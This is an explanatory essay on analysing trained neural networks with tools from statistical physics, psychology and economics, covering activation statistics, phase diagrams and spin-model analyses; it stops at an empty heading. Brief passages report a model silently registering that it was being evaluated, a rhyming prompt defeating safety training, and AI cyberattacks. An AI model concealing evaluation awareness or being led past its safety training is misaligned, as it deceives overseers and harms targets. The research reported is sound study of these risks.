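# Studying Trained Neural Networks with Methods from Statistical Physics, Psychology and Economics

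## What it means to study a trained network as a natural object

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them gradually until the network does well on a large collection of examples. The weights then stay fixed while people use the network. The language models behind chatbots are neural networks, and the largest have trillions of weights. Some researchers now study trained networks much as other scientists study a gas, an animal or a market. They take measurements, run experiments and test theories, often with methods borrowed from statistical physics, psychology and economics.

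It may seem odd to investigate a machine that people built. With ordinary software, an engineer who wonders why the program did something can read the code. The makers of a network can read its code too, but the code is short and explains little. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what goes into a network: an architecture (which operations follow which), a set of data, a task with a score, and a learning rule. In its simplest form the learning rule is one line:

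θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) stands for all the weights after t steps of training, and L is the loss, which is large when the network's answers are bad. ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction, with the learning rate η setting the size of the step. A student can learn this equation in an afternoon, but nobody can tell from it what the weights will encode after a very large number of steps on text from the internet. Simon and colleagues therefore attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than secrecy, since every part can be inspected but the parts interact in too many ways to follow.

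### What there is to observe

Suppose someone asks a language model whether it would rather have one cup of coffee today (A) or two cups next week (B). The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through many layers of small units called neurons. If a neuron with weights 2 and −1 receives the values 3 and 1, it computes 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and passes the 5 on. The weights stay the same for the next question, but the 5 is an activation, a number the network computes for this particular input. A transformer, the design that most language models use, also keeps a running total for each token, called the residual stream. This is a list of numbers, often several thousand, to which every layer adds its result.

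The model's final output is a probability for every token that could come next, such as 0.7 for "A", 0.2 for "B" and the remaining 0.1 spread over all other tokens. An experimenter who repeats the question with different numbers of cups and waiting times also collects a record of choices.

Statistical physics works mainly on a network's weights and activations. Like the molecules in a gas, these are too numerous to follow one by one, so physicists treat them as an ensemble, a collection of possible states with a probability for each, and describe it by averages and spreads. Sometimes a single measured quantity, called an order parameter, is enough to identify a system's large-scale state. In a magnet, it is the average alignment of the atoms. Heating the magnet far enough makes this alignment disappear in an abrupt change called a phase transition, which is sharper in larger systems.

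Psychologists start from outputs. They study constructs, which are properties such as anxiety or extraversion that can't be observed directly and have to be inferred from several measurements. A test is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated or reworded, and valid if it measures the construct it is meant to. A bathroom scale that always shows five kilos too many is reliable, even though its readings are wrong.

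Economists study choices, and their basic tool is the utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score so that the subject chooses the outcome with the higher score. In practice, the three fields overlap. Researchers have recently looked for psychologists' constructs in the activations, and all three fields benefit from intervention, which means deliberately changing an input, an activation or a weight to see what follows.

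### Who proposes it

In 1969 Herbert Simon asked whether there could be an "artificial" science, meaning knowledge about artificial objects. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) took up the question in *Machine behaviour* and proposed studying intelligent machines as ethologists study animals. They borrowed the four questions that the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked about any behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how the individual develops it, what function it serves, and how it evolved. They argued that a full account of a trading program needs all four answers, as a full account of a bird's song does. Their examples were mostly systems such as news rankings, pricing software and self-driving cars. They also complained that the people studying machines were mostly the people who had built them, who rarely had any training in behavioural experiments, while behavioural scientists could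 seldom judge the engineering.

Physicists started instead from the parts. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, begins with the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 argument that large collections of simple things have properties that are hard to predict from the individual things, as water is wet and a single water molecule is not. A network has billions of interacting weights, and Ganguli expects the tools that physicists made for such collections to work there too. Liu (2026), in *What's the difference -- (physics of) AI, physics, math and interpretability*, goes further and calls the physics of AI an easier game than physics. Physicists do not know whether their smallest particles are really the smallest, and they waited centuries for good microscopes, whereas in a network the smallest parts are known and everything is visible. Liu finds the step between levels hard, from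 neurons to larger working parts to behaviour, and admits to having "no clue" yet how to describe that step in general.

Simon and colleagues offer the most developed programme. They want a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory that predicts the coarse statistics of training and of the trained network. They mean the comparison with mechanics fairly literally: the weights move through a space of possible values as a body moves through physical space, the gradient ∇L acts as a force, and training settles at a low point of the loss as a ball settles in a valley. The evidence that such a theory is on its way includes scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and data, and a result about learning rates that engineers already use. Normally the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so a value found on a small network is wrong for a large one. Theorists worked out how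 to rescale the settings with width so that the best learning rate stays nearly constant, and engineers can now tune a small network and use the same value on a large one. The theory strictly holds only for infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues concede that it does not fully explain why the method works so well at real widths.

They do not think mechanics will be enough. In their scheme, learning mechanics is the physics of deep learning, and mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers a network's internal mechanisms, is its biology. A third level, psychology, covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals. Physics gives exact statements that are too low-level to answer questions about meaning, while the meaningful statements biology gives so far rest largely on human judgement. They point out that nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats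 by their pixels, which is why people trained networks to do it. Economics has no level of its own, though a study of choices would presumably belong with goals under psychology. The scheme is a plan for dividing the work, and Liu is stuck on the connections between its levels. Learning mechanics is also mainly about how training proceeds, whereas much of the physics that researchers apply to a finished network can use only its weights and activations.

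Interpretability is an unusual natural science because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, its objects are both artificial and formal. Researchers study a network by experiment, even though it is a mathematical function and one might expect them to prove theorems about it. They already have the mathematics and are trying to interpret it, whereas other natural scientists look for mathematics that fits their observations. The paper compares them to a physicist who can see and move every atom, or a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell, but who still cannot explain the animal's behaviour. The quantities that would explain a network's behaviour, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call features, are generally not single weights or neurons, so researchers have to propose them and test for them, as physicists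 did with subatomic particles.

Studying a trained network as a natural object leaves a lot of room for the habits of whichever field does it first. *Is AI Physical?* (Greenspan, 2025) supports a physics of AI but warns against settling on one discipline's point of view too early. Theorists in physics like simple assumptions and tend to treat any spread of values as a bell curve, which may not fit text scraped from the web. Greenspan also raises the possibility that the tricks of physics work in physics because they rest on four centuries of established physics, which the study of networks lacks. The same worry applies to psychology, where questionnaires rest on decades of work with human respondents.

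### Why interest has grown

One reason is that leading laboratories have turned away from the most direct route to understanding networks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one of the best-known interpretability teams. For years that team aimed to understand networks fully by taking them apart into interpretable components and describing how the components work together. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team's priorities shifted substantially over the past year. It now puts more effort into safety work that should be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and into describing what goes on in a model at several levels of abstraction. Lindsey gives practical reasons for the shift. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, so people who read only the text miss more, and investigators have had to explain real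 incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering, which Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

If a complete account of a network's parts is a long way off and the model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide, then coarser descriptions become more useful. The older sciences offer such descriptions of complicated things, though neither team concluded that the answer lies in physics or psychology.

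Some researchers think the parts of a trained network are easier to interpret than the field had supposed. Interpretability researchers had long believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. The standard example was a neuron in an image network that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that they misread the evidence. In the image network that had supplied much of that evidence, almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100 percent of those neurons were. A companion study of language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that neurons are sparse, meaning that few of them matter at any one moment, and that short descriptions predict when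 they fire. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the blogger testingthewaters highlights the result that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. The blogger adds that nobody outside the big laboratories knows whether this holds for their unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of it to.

Cammarata presents the claim as a working hypothesis, and it may well be right. If so, the biology of networks would be much easier. But a good description of every neuron would not by itself explain why a model takes the coffee today, because it would leave open how the neurons together produce a choice.

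### The experimenter's position

Trained networks are easier to observe and experiment on than the systems physicists, psychologists and economists usually study. A physicist can measure the pressure of a gas but cannot track its molecules. When a psychologist asks a volunteer the same question twice, the volunteer remembers the first answer, and an economist cannot rerun last year's market with a different interest rate. A researcher studying a network can record every activation, copy the model, put the same question to a thousand copies that have no memory of one another, and then alter one number in the middle of the computation and run it again. Repeating a run with the same random draws gives the same result.

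The most obvious difficulty in studying trained networks is limited access. Rahwan and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that outsiders can often see only a commercial system's inputs and outputs, and that remains true of many of the strongest models. Academics cannot afford to train the largest models, so they often study small ones and hope that their findings carry over. Liu notes that a phenomenon may grow with model size, shrink, or turn into something else, and the case for studying small models depends on phenomena not usually shrinking. Another difficulty is that a thousand answers from one model, even from separate copies, are measurements of a single subject. They reveal much about that model but very little about models in general, and a researcher who treats them as answers from a thousand respondents will get error bars that are far too small.

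A complete record of a system does not guarantee that we understand it. When neuroscientists tried their own methods on a microprocessor whose design they knew completely, they learned little about how it worked. A network's raw numbers need translation before a person can use them, and the translation can go wrong. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to turn an activation into text and a second copy to turn the text back into the activation. The training rewards a close match between the original and reconstructed activations but does not directly reward a true description, so the researchers checked their findings by independent means.

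One of those findings points to a problem that does not arise with gases. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases in which the model registered that it was under evaluation but did not mention it. Psychologists are familiar with subjects who behave differently when tested. Language models add a worse problem, because their training text includes published questionnaires, classic experiments and papers discussing them, so a model may simply reproduce the textbook answer from that text.

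### Four questions for every method

These conditions suggest what to ask of any method borrowed from another field to study networks. A test case is an economist who wants to fit a utility function to the model's answers to the coffee offers.

1. What does the method assume? A utility function assumes that the subject ranks the offers and that the ranking holds still from one question to the next.

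2. Does a network meet the assumption? The economist can swap the labels, so that A now stands for two cups next week. If the model goes on answering "A", the data show a habit about letters, and there is no ranking of offers to measure.

3. Does the result describe, predict or show a cause? Scores that fit the answers already on file describe them. Scores that also give the right answer for new offers predict. Neither shows what inside the model produces the choice; Greenspan's reminder is that Ptolemy's circles upon circles predicted the motions of the planets as well as Kepler's laws did. To show a cause, someone has to intervene, for instance by changing an activation that seems to carry the length of the wait, and see whether the choices shift accordingly.

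4. What would refute it? Suppose the model takes one cup today over two next week, two next week over three next month, and three next month over one today. No set of scores can fit that, because each offer would need a higher score than the next all the way round the circle. Since a model's answers are partly random, a few such circles will turn up by chance, and the economist has to settle in advance how many would count against the theory.

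## Treating activations as an ensemble

A researcher can treat a network's activations as an ensemble by collecting many of them, reducing them to a few averages, and looking for an equation that describes how the averages change from layer to layer. Anyone with access to a model's internals can do this without a theory of what the individual neurons mean.

### From a cloud of points to an equation

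The researcher chooses a collection of inputs, such as all the tokens of one long document, then runs the network on them and records the residual stream of every token after every layer. If the document has 10,000 tokens and the model keeps 4,000 numbers for each, every layer gives a cloud of 10,000 points in a space of 4,000 dimensions. The researcher replaces each cloud with a few summary numbers, such as the position of its centre and the width of its spread. Treating depth as time, the researcher then fits an equation of motion to the way these numbers change from layer to layer.

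A common summary number is the participation ratio, which measures how many directions a cloud spreads in. Any cloud has a set of perpendicular axes along which its coordinates are uncorrelated. The variances along these axes are the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the cloud's covariance matrix C, a table of how each pair of coordinates varies together. The participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

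If the cloud spreads equally along k axes and not at all along the others, the ratio is k. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that people prefer the ratio to a count of the axes with nonzero variance because a tiny variance along one more axis raises the count by one but hardly changes the ratio.

The ratio comes out too low when there is little data. Chun and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, a measurement with P inputs and Q neurons gives roughly

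1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true

A cloud with a true dimension of 117 therefore appears to have a dimension of about 53 when measured with 100 tokens and 4,000 neurons. A researcher who compares short prompts with long ones may find a difference in dimension that is due only to the token counts. The paper supplies a corrected estimator.

What the averages describe depends on which activations are collected. Tokens from one document share a subject and a style, so the spread of their activations measures variation within a text. Comparing the mean activations of many documents shows how texts differ from one another. A model predicts the next word from the last token's vector, so collecting the last tokens of thousands of unrelated passages samples the range of states from which the model might continue. One can also choose what counts as time, either following a token up through the layers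 or staying at one layer and following the newest token as the model writes.

Results from one collection may not hold for another. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, found that 40 directions accounted for about 50 percent of the variance when models worked through standard reasoning problems, but about 87 percent for a collection of dialogues containing misinformation.

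### Rotation, stretch and noise

Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, cut Thoreau's *Walden* into 50-token passages and ran several thousand of them through GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 24 layers that represents each token with 1,024 numbers. They followed only the last token of each passage. Although the passages were largely unrelated, their paths through the layers ran close together.

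To find out how many dimensions mattered, they kept only the axes along which the activations varied most after each layer, deleted the rest, and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. With 256 of the 1,024 axes left, the change was about a tenth of the typical difference between the outputs for two unrelated passages. The axes rotate slowly with depth, so the network uses only about a quarter of the space at any one layer but all of it across the layers.

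They then fitted an equation for where a token will be τ layers after layer t:

x(t+τ) = R(t+τ) Λ(t,τ) R(t)ᵀ x(t) + w(t,τ)

Here x(t) is the token's position after layer t. R(t)ᵀ converts that position to coordinates along the cloud's axes at that layer, Λ scales each coordinate by as much as the cloud has widened along that axis, and R(t+τ) rotates the result to the axes of the later cloud. If a token is 2 units out along an axis and the cloud becomes three times as wide in that direction, the equation predicts it will be 6 units out along the corresponding new axis. The remainder, w, is the prediction error, which the equation treats as random noise.

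As a check, Sarfati and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which can only draw a flat boundary between two clouds, to tell real positions from predicted ones. It was right 46 to 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and was most accurate on the longer extrapolations. I would not put much weight on this result, because R and Λ come from the later cloud itself.

The predicted cloud has the same axes and widths as the real one by construction, so a flat boundary would separate them poorly even if the individual points had swapped places. The pattern in the errors is better evidence because the equation does not guarantee it. Over most of the network, the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero and were about equally large in every direction, and their variance grew by a factor of about 1.2 per layer.

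The pattern also depends on training. Resetting GPT-2's weights to random values made the paths nearly straight and parallel, and the distribution of errors was then far from a bell curve. With only layers 13 to 24 reset, tokens moved normally through layer 12 and then wandered near the positions they had reached. In the trained model, strings of random tokens followed a path close to that of real English, though a linear classifier could distinguish the two at every layer. Much of the common path therefore comes from the network and has little to do with the meaning of the text.

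Llama 2 7B, a larger model from Meta, behaved like GPT-2. In Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models, the errors at the last layer were much larger than the equation predicts. Every model departed from the equation in the first few layers. Sarfati and colleagues suspect that later fine-tuning disturbed the outermost layers, but they did not test this. In a follow-up talk, *Large Language Models Think in Curved Space*, Liu, Sarfati and colleagues report that models pass through distinct learning stages, which can be seen in the paths.

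### Two coordinates for a document

An equation with a rotation matrix for every layer is still a large object. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, reduce each layer to two numbers per document. Let δ be the arrow from the centre of all the other documents' tokens to the centre of this document's tokens, and let C be the covariance matrix of the tokens within the document. The two numbers are

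u = |δ|² / √(tr C²)  and  d = (tr C)² / tr C²

where tr C is the sum of the eigenvalues of C and tr C² is the sum of their squares. The document dimension d is the participation ratio again. The document distinguishability u is large when a document's tokens lie far from those of other documents, compared with how much they differ among themselves.

Suppose C has eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1, and |δ|² = 3. Then tr C = 6 and tr C² = 16 + 1 + 1 = 18, so d = 36/18 = 2 and u = 3/√18 ≈ 0.71. The tokens vary in three directions, but d is only 2 because they vary much more in one direction than in the other two. Multiplying every activation by ten would change neither d nor u, so both can be compared across models whose activations have different scales.

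These coordinates do carry some information about the text. Song and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which of 96 documents a token came from, using only that token's activations. Across 155 layers of five models, accuracy rose with u/(√d + u). This is roughly the average similarity between two tokens from the same document, and it equals one third in the example.

The documents were books, scientific papers and government reports, 32 of each kind. The models read the first 16,384 tokens of each document. The eight trained models had 28 to 48 layers and came from five families, though five were versions of Alibaba's Qwen. For comparison, the team made 156 untrained runs by replacing the weights inside the layers with random numbers of various sizes.

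In the trained models, u rose quickly in the early layers and slowly afterwards, while d changed little. All eight ended near u = 1.08 and d = 117, typically within about 20 percent. The untrained runs scattered much more widely. Most runs with small random weights drifted towards what the paper calls collapse, where u is large, d is small and the tokens of a document become nearly identical. Most runs with large random weights drifted towards noise, where u is small, d is large and the documents become hard to tell apart. Song and colleagues call the central region the working phase and the area around it the drifting phase.

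The agreement among the eight models is the strongest result in the paper. The claim that trained models fall in the working region is weaker, because the team used the trained and untrained labels to define that region. They pooled the points from the deeper half of every network, labelled each as trained or untrained, and called a location "working" if trained points made up more than half of the weighted total among its 2,000 nearest neighbours. This made it almost inevitable that trained models would fall inside the region. Even so, 8 of the 156 untrained runs also fell mostly inside it.

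### An equation of motion for the layers

Some untrained runs passed through the central region on their way elsewhere, so position alone could not separate the two groups. Song and colleagues therefore looked at movement. They wrote x(t) for the pair (log₁₀ u, log₁₀ d) at layer t and v(t) for the latest step, x(t) − x(t−1), and fitted

v(t+1) = α v(t) + F(x(t)) + η(t)

This is a Langevin equation, which physicists use to describe a grain of pollen in water, pushed by steady forces and by countless kicks from molecules that nobody tracks. The force F depends only on the document's position on the diagram. The term α v(t) is inertia, a tendency to continue in the direction of the last step, and η(t) represents the kicks. Sarfati and colleagues put their own equation into a similar form by interpolating between layers.

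The fitted inertia α was 0.287 for the untrained runs and −0.001 for the trained models, which is zero within the error. The forces around the common end point also differed. In untrained runs they formed a saddle, pointing towards the end point along one line and away from it along the other, while in trained models they pointed inwards from every side.

The bowl is very shallow. Differences between documents' paths shrink by about 1.1 percent per layer in trained models, so more than two thirds of a difference would remain after 30 layers. In untrained runs, the differences grow by about 2.2 percent per layer. The estimated force in trained models is less than two error bars above zero, but it stayed positive under every change of settings tried. Separate estimates for each of the eight models were also all positive, so the sign is probably right.

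In trained models, the typical force was about half as large as the typical kick, so a document's movement at the next layer depends more on things outside the equation than on the document's two coordinates. In untrained runs, forces were about twice as large as kicks. The equation describes the slow movement of many documents but would predict the movement of any single one poorly.

### The jump in Pythia

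Song and colleagues then measured 19 of the 154 published snapshots from a single training run of Pythia-1.4B, an open model. Between training steps 256 and 512, the share of deep-layer points in the working region jumped from almost none to the great majority, and the inertia fell to about zero. The contraction rate, which measures how fast paths draw together, became positive without a comparable jump.

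They interpret this as a phase transition. The published run has no snapshot between steps 256 and 512, so a change spread smoothly over those 256 steps would look the same as an abrupt one. Also, a single network cannot show whether the change gets sharper in larger networks.

At step 0, before any training, 89 percent of Pythia's deep-layer points already lay in the working region. The team still assigns step 0 to the drifting phase, because its inertia matched that of untrained networks and its documents were still moving steadily in one direction. That argument is reasonable, but someone who looked only at the diagram would have mistaken a network with random weights for a trained one. Step 0 may also be a fairer example of an untrained network than the 156 runs, which kept the trained models' embeddings, the learned vectors that represent each token at the input. The comparison in those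 runs is therefore between trained layers and random layers that receive trained inputs.

The other complication is that Pythia ended far from the eight models, at u = 0.63 and d = 27. Its document dimension is less than a quarter of theirs, and on the logarithmic diagram it is about eight times as far from their end point as they typically are. Pythia could read only 2,048 tokens of each document, but by the formula of Chun and colleagues, that many tokens would lower a true dimension of 117 only to about 111. The formula treats tokens as independent, which neighbouring words are not, and a shorter extract may itself contain less variety, so text length could still explain some of the gap. For now, (1.08, 117) is the end point of eight fairly similar models on one set of documents, and there is little reason to expect other trained models to share it.

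### Sentences and tokens as the clock

Carson and Reisizadeh applied a similar equation to models that reason in writing. They recorded the last layer's state at the end of each sentence, which gave about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence steps across eight models. A single linear rule explained about 51 percent of the variation in the next state. Letting the rule switch between four regimes raised this to about 68 percent on paths not used in the fitting.

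They interpret the regimes as phases of reasoning, such as breaking a problem down or getting stuck in a loop. The statistics support having several regimes but don't establish what each one represents. The fitted rules carried over poorly between models. Rules fitted to Llama-2-70B on arithmetic problems explained 73 percent of the variation for the same model and task and 65 percent for the same model on another task, but only 37 percent for Mistral-7B on that other task. Such an equation seems to describe how one model behaves more than any general law of reasoning.

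Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, asked whether written reasoning is chaotic. A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. They took a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights, made it always choose the most probable token to remove randomness, and very slightly altered the numbers representing the prompt. In about 90 percent of cases, the original and altered runs at first produced exactly the same words. During this stretch they differed only in their activations, and the difference sometimes shrank. Eventually it changed the choice of one token, after which the texts quickly diverged.

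Exponential curves mostly fitted this badly, as Jaca and colleagues acknowledge. The model chooses only one token at each step, so small differences stay hidden until they change that choice. This makes the usual measure of chaos, the rate of exponential growth, hard to apply. The experiment does show that the model's reasoning is sensitive to tiny changes. Jaca and colleagues also limited how many previous tokens the model could attend to. With a medium-sized limit, the altered prompt fell outside that range before it had changed any word, and the two texts never diverged. The results on generated text come from one small model.

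### What the physics assumes

Sarfati and colleagues state explicitly that a single pass through a network is deterministic. They include a random term in these equations because they predict from one token's position and ignore the rest of the passage. Two documents with the same u and d may be about completely different things, and the next layer may well treat them differently. An equation that includes only u and d has to represent that difference as random. Generating text can add real randomness, since software usually draws each token at random according to its probability.

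Physicists also treat the motion of gas molecules as random, even though the molecules follow definite laws. They can do this because collisions scramble the motion very quickly. Nobody has shown that layers scramble activations in this way, and there is reason to doubt it, since a network has to preserve information about its input. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that the meaning of a text lies in the individual variation around the common path. If so, the noise term in their equation includes most of what a reader would want to know.

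A gas left alone also settles into equilibrium, after which its temperature and volume are enough to predict a great deal about it. A network's computation stops after a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights, and its activations may not have settled by then. In the untrained runs they were still moving at the last layer measured. The fits can still be valid, because a Langevin equation doesn't require equilibrium. But "phase" normally refers to the state a large system settles into, and Song and colleagues have to infer that state from the deeper half of networks with a few dozen layers. They also assume that the force at a given point on the diagram is the same in every layer. The odd behaviour that Sarfati and colleagues found in the first and last layers gives reason to doubt that assumption, although the newer study leaves out the final layer.

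Even a perfect separation of trained from untrained networks would not show what the trained ones had learned. The eight models come from four developers with different data and training methods, and only one model had further training after the initial stage. Yet all eight arrived at nearly the same point. This regularity is interesting, but it also means that we can learn very little from the point about how the models differ, including which facts they have learned or which requests they refuse.

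It is also unclear whether the two coordinates affect the model's predictions. Sarfati and colleagues found that deleting dimensions changed the output, which is evidence that the remaining dimensions matter. Song and colleagues randomised whole layers, which changes everything at once. A more direct test would be to push a trained model's documents away from the common end point without changing the weights, and measure whether its predictions worsen more than after an equally large push in another direction.

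### Averages and rare failures

For safety, the most serious objection is that averages hide rare events. *Interpretability through two lenses* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that researchers should look for simple laws of whole networks as well as dissecting them into parts. A commenter replied that a single rhyming sentence may be enough to make a leading model ignore its safety training, and that a method averaging millions of parameters into one number is "blind to the event we need to prevent."

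The arithmetic supports the commenter. If one prompt in a million puts the activations ten times further from the centre than usual, the average moves by a hundred-thousandth of the usual spread. The methods of Song and colleagues are even less sensitive to such prompts, because they first discard tokens with unusually large activations and then take medians over documents. These are sensible ways to get a stable picture of ordinary text, but they remove the cases that would worry a safety researcher.

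The essay's author answered that the detailed work is useful too, and that the two approaches complement each other. *Interpretability through two lenses* compares them to a microscope, which shows the wiring, and a telescope, which might show large-scale patterns that nobody would notice from close up. Simon and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their learning mechanics aims to predict the average case accurately and leaves aside guarantees about the worst case. This seems a fair defence of the research, because averages can help to answer questions about bulk behaviour, such as whether a training run has gone wrong or whether the last layer works differently from the others. But it doesn't justify using a healthy-looking average as evidence that a model is safe.

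Some researchers also use activations to estimate the probabilities of rare events, not just averages. If a model produces a certain output once in a billion prompts, ordinary sampling would take about a billion prompts to produce it once. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) introduced several ways to avoid this. One splits each recorded activation into a part that favours the rare output and a part that does not, then combines every first part with every second part. A thousand real activations give a million artificial ones, some of which may produce the output even if none of the real ones did.

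The trick assumes that the two parts are independent. The method first rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, even though x determines x². *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the method tends to overestimate rare events, and replaced the recombination with a search in stages. Each stage generates more activations like those that already go some way towards the rare output, and keeps the ones that go further. Multiplying the proportions kept at each stage gives the estimated probability. If one in ten were kept at each of nine stages, the estimate would be one in a billion.

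The staged search was less biased than the older method. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, it did better in two of the three small models tested and about equally well in the third. When underestimates counted as much worse, as they might in a safety audit, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. The staged search draws activations from a fitted distribution, which may be wrong in the tail, where data are scarcest. Both methods need someone to specify the dangerous output in advance. In these tests that output was a single token, and the largest model had four layers.

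## Energy functions, phase transitions and scaling laws

Statistical physics can describe a large system without an equation of motion, by assigning an energy to each possible state of the system and calculating from the energies how likely each state is. Researchers have tried this method on networks' weights, and have used ideas developed from it to study the text that models write and how models improve with size.

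### Spins and energies

The textbook case is the Ising model, a simplified magnet. Each atom i has a spin s_i, which is +1 if it points up and −1 if it points down. A state s is a list of all the spins, and its energy is

H(s) = −Σ J_ij s_i s_j

The sum runs over pairs of atoms, and the coupling J_ij measures how strongly atoms i and j influence each other. A positive coupling lowers the energy when the two spins agree, and a negative one lowers it when they differ. At temperature T, the probability of a state follows the Boltzmann distribution,

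P(s) = exp(−H(s)/T) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(−H(s)/T) over all states and makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a system has two spins with a coupling of 1. The energy is −1 when they agree and +1 when they differ. At T = 1, each agreeing state has weight e ≈ 2.72 and each differing state has weight 1/e ≈ 0.37, so the spins agree 88 percent of the time. At T = 10 they agree only 55 percent of the time. At very high temperatures all states become equally likely, and near zero temperature the system is almost always in one of the states with the lowest energy.

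This also applies to systems other than magnets. For example, the spins could be neurons that are on or off. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (Hohm, 2026) treats the energy as any function that assigns a number to each state, and the temperature as a parameter whose physical meaning can be ignored.

Couplings of both signs make the model much harder. If A and B have a positive coupling, B and C a positive one, and A and C a negative one, then no arrangement of the three spins satisfies all three couplings. Physicists call this frustration. A large system with a lot of frustration is called a spin glass. It has many different low-energy states and will settle into a different one each time it cools. Neural networks also have both positive and negative weights, so it is natural to compare them to spin glasses.

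### Taking the couplings from the weights

The simplest way to turn a network into an Ising model is to make each neuron a spin and use the weight between two neurons as their coupling. Stosic, Stosic and Stosic did this with 11 published transformers in *Ising models of deep neural networks* (2022). BERT-base, an early language model, became 65,280 spins with 71 million couplings. They estimated how many arrangements of the spins have each energy, and measured the range between the lowest and highest energies. For comparison, they shuffled the weights into random positions.

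The range was wider for the trained weights in all 11 models. For BERT-base it was 2.74 per spin, compared with 0.90 after shuffling. In one image model, though, it was 0.44 before shuffling and 0.43 after, and the shuffled version of GPT-2 medium reached a lower energy than the trained one. Training evidently leaves some large-scale arrangement in the weights of most of these models. This arrangement appears only when several layers are included, so it is not a property of any single layer's weights.

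Stosic and colleagues suggest using the range to judge how well a network is trained without test data, but the range barely differed between a damaged GPT-2 and a ruined one, which is evidence against their suggestion. After they shuffled 20 percent of the model's weights, the range had already fallen to 3.00, the same as for a complete shuffle. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was about 31 percent worse on one benchmark. With half the weights shuffled, perplexity was almost 10,000 percent worse and the range was 2.96.

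Barney, Winer and Galitski (2024), in *Neural Networks as Spin Models*, tracked the spin system through training. Their networks had three hidden layers of 512 neurons and learned to recognise handwritten digits. They proved that before training, when the weights are random, the spins form a spin glass at low temperature. Early in training, the glass was replaced by a single dominant arrangement of the spins (and its mirror image, with every spin flipped), which they call hidden order. The temperature at which this order melts then rose as a power of training time, with an exponent of about 0.19 in the ordinary network. The exponent dropped to about 0.07 at about the time the error rate stopped improving.

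The melting temperature can rise without any added structure, because the Boltzmann distribution depends only on the couplings divided by T, so doubling every weight doubles the melting temperature. Barney and colleagues also looked at the eigenvalues of the coupling table, which measure the strengths of the separate patterns in it. Most of the eigenvalues kept the same distribution, while a few grew and separated from the rest, so the order comes from a few strong patterns. They speculate that these patterns encode the digit task, but have not shown it.

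*A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) measures the overlap between states of the spin system. Li sampled 1,000 states at each temperature and, for every pair, averaged s_i s_i′ over all the spins, where s_i and s_i′ are the values of spin i in the two states. The overlap is 1 if the states are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated. At low temperatures, the states of trained networks overlapped much more than those of random ones.

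In the most interesting result, the overlaps rose substantially between two points in one training run, although the loss and test accuracy (over 99.9 percent) were practically the same at both points and the weights had similar histograms. Nobody knows whether this late change in the weights matters, since further training did not improve accuracy on this easy task. Li also found that networks trained on wrongly labelled examples kept a high overlap up to higher temperatures, and hopes that curves of overlap against temperature could reveal hidden vulnerabilities in a published model.

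None of these spin systems reproduces the network's computation. A coupling acts in both directions and the spins keep flipping until they reach equilibrium, whereas a network passes its activations forward once and stops. For their transformers, Stosic and colleagues also left out the biases, normalisation steps and residual connections. The temperature has no counterpart in the original network. These studies therefore examine how training arranges the weights and don't show what the network does with any particular input. Many physicists instead use the training loss as an energy for the weights, and Winer and Hanin (2025), in *Deep Neural Nets as Hamiltonians*, use the output of an untrained network as an energy for its inputs.

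### Fitting the couplings to recorded activity

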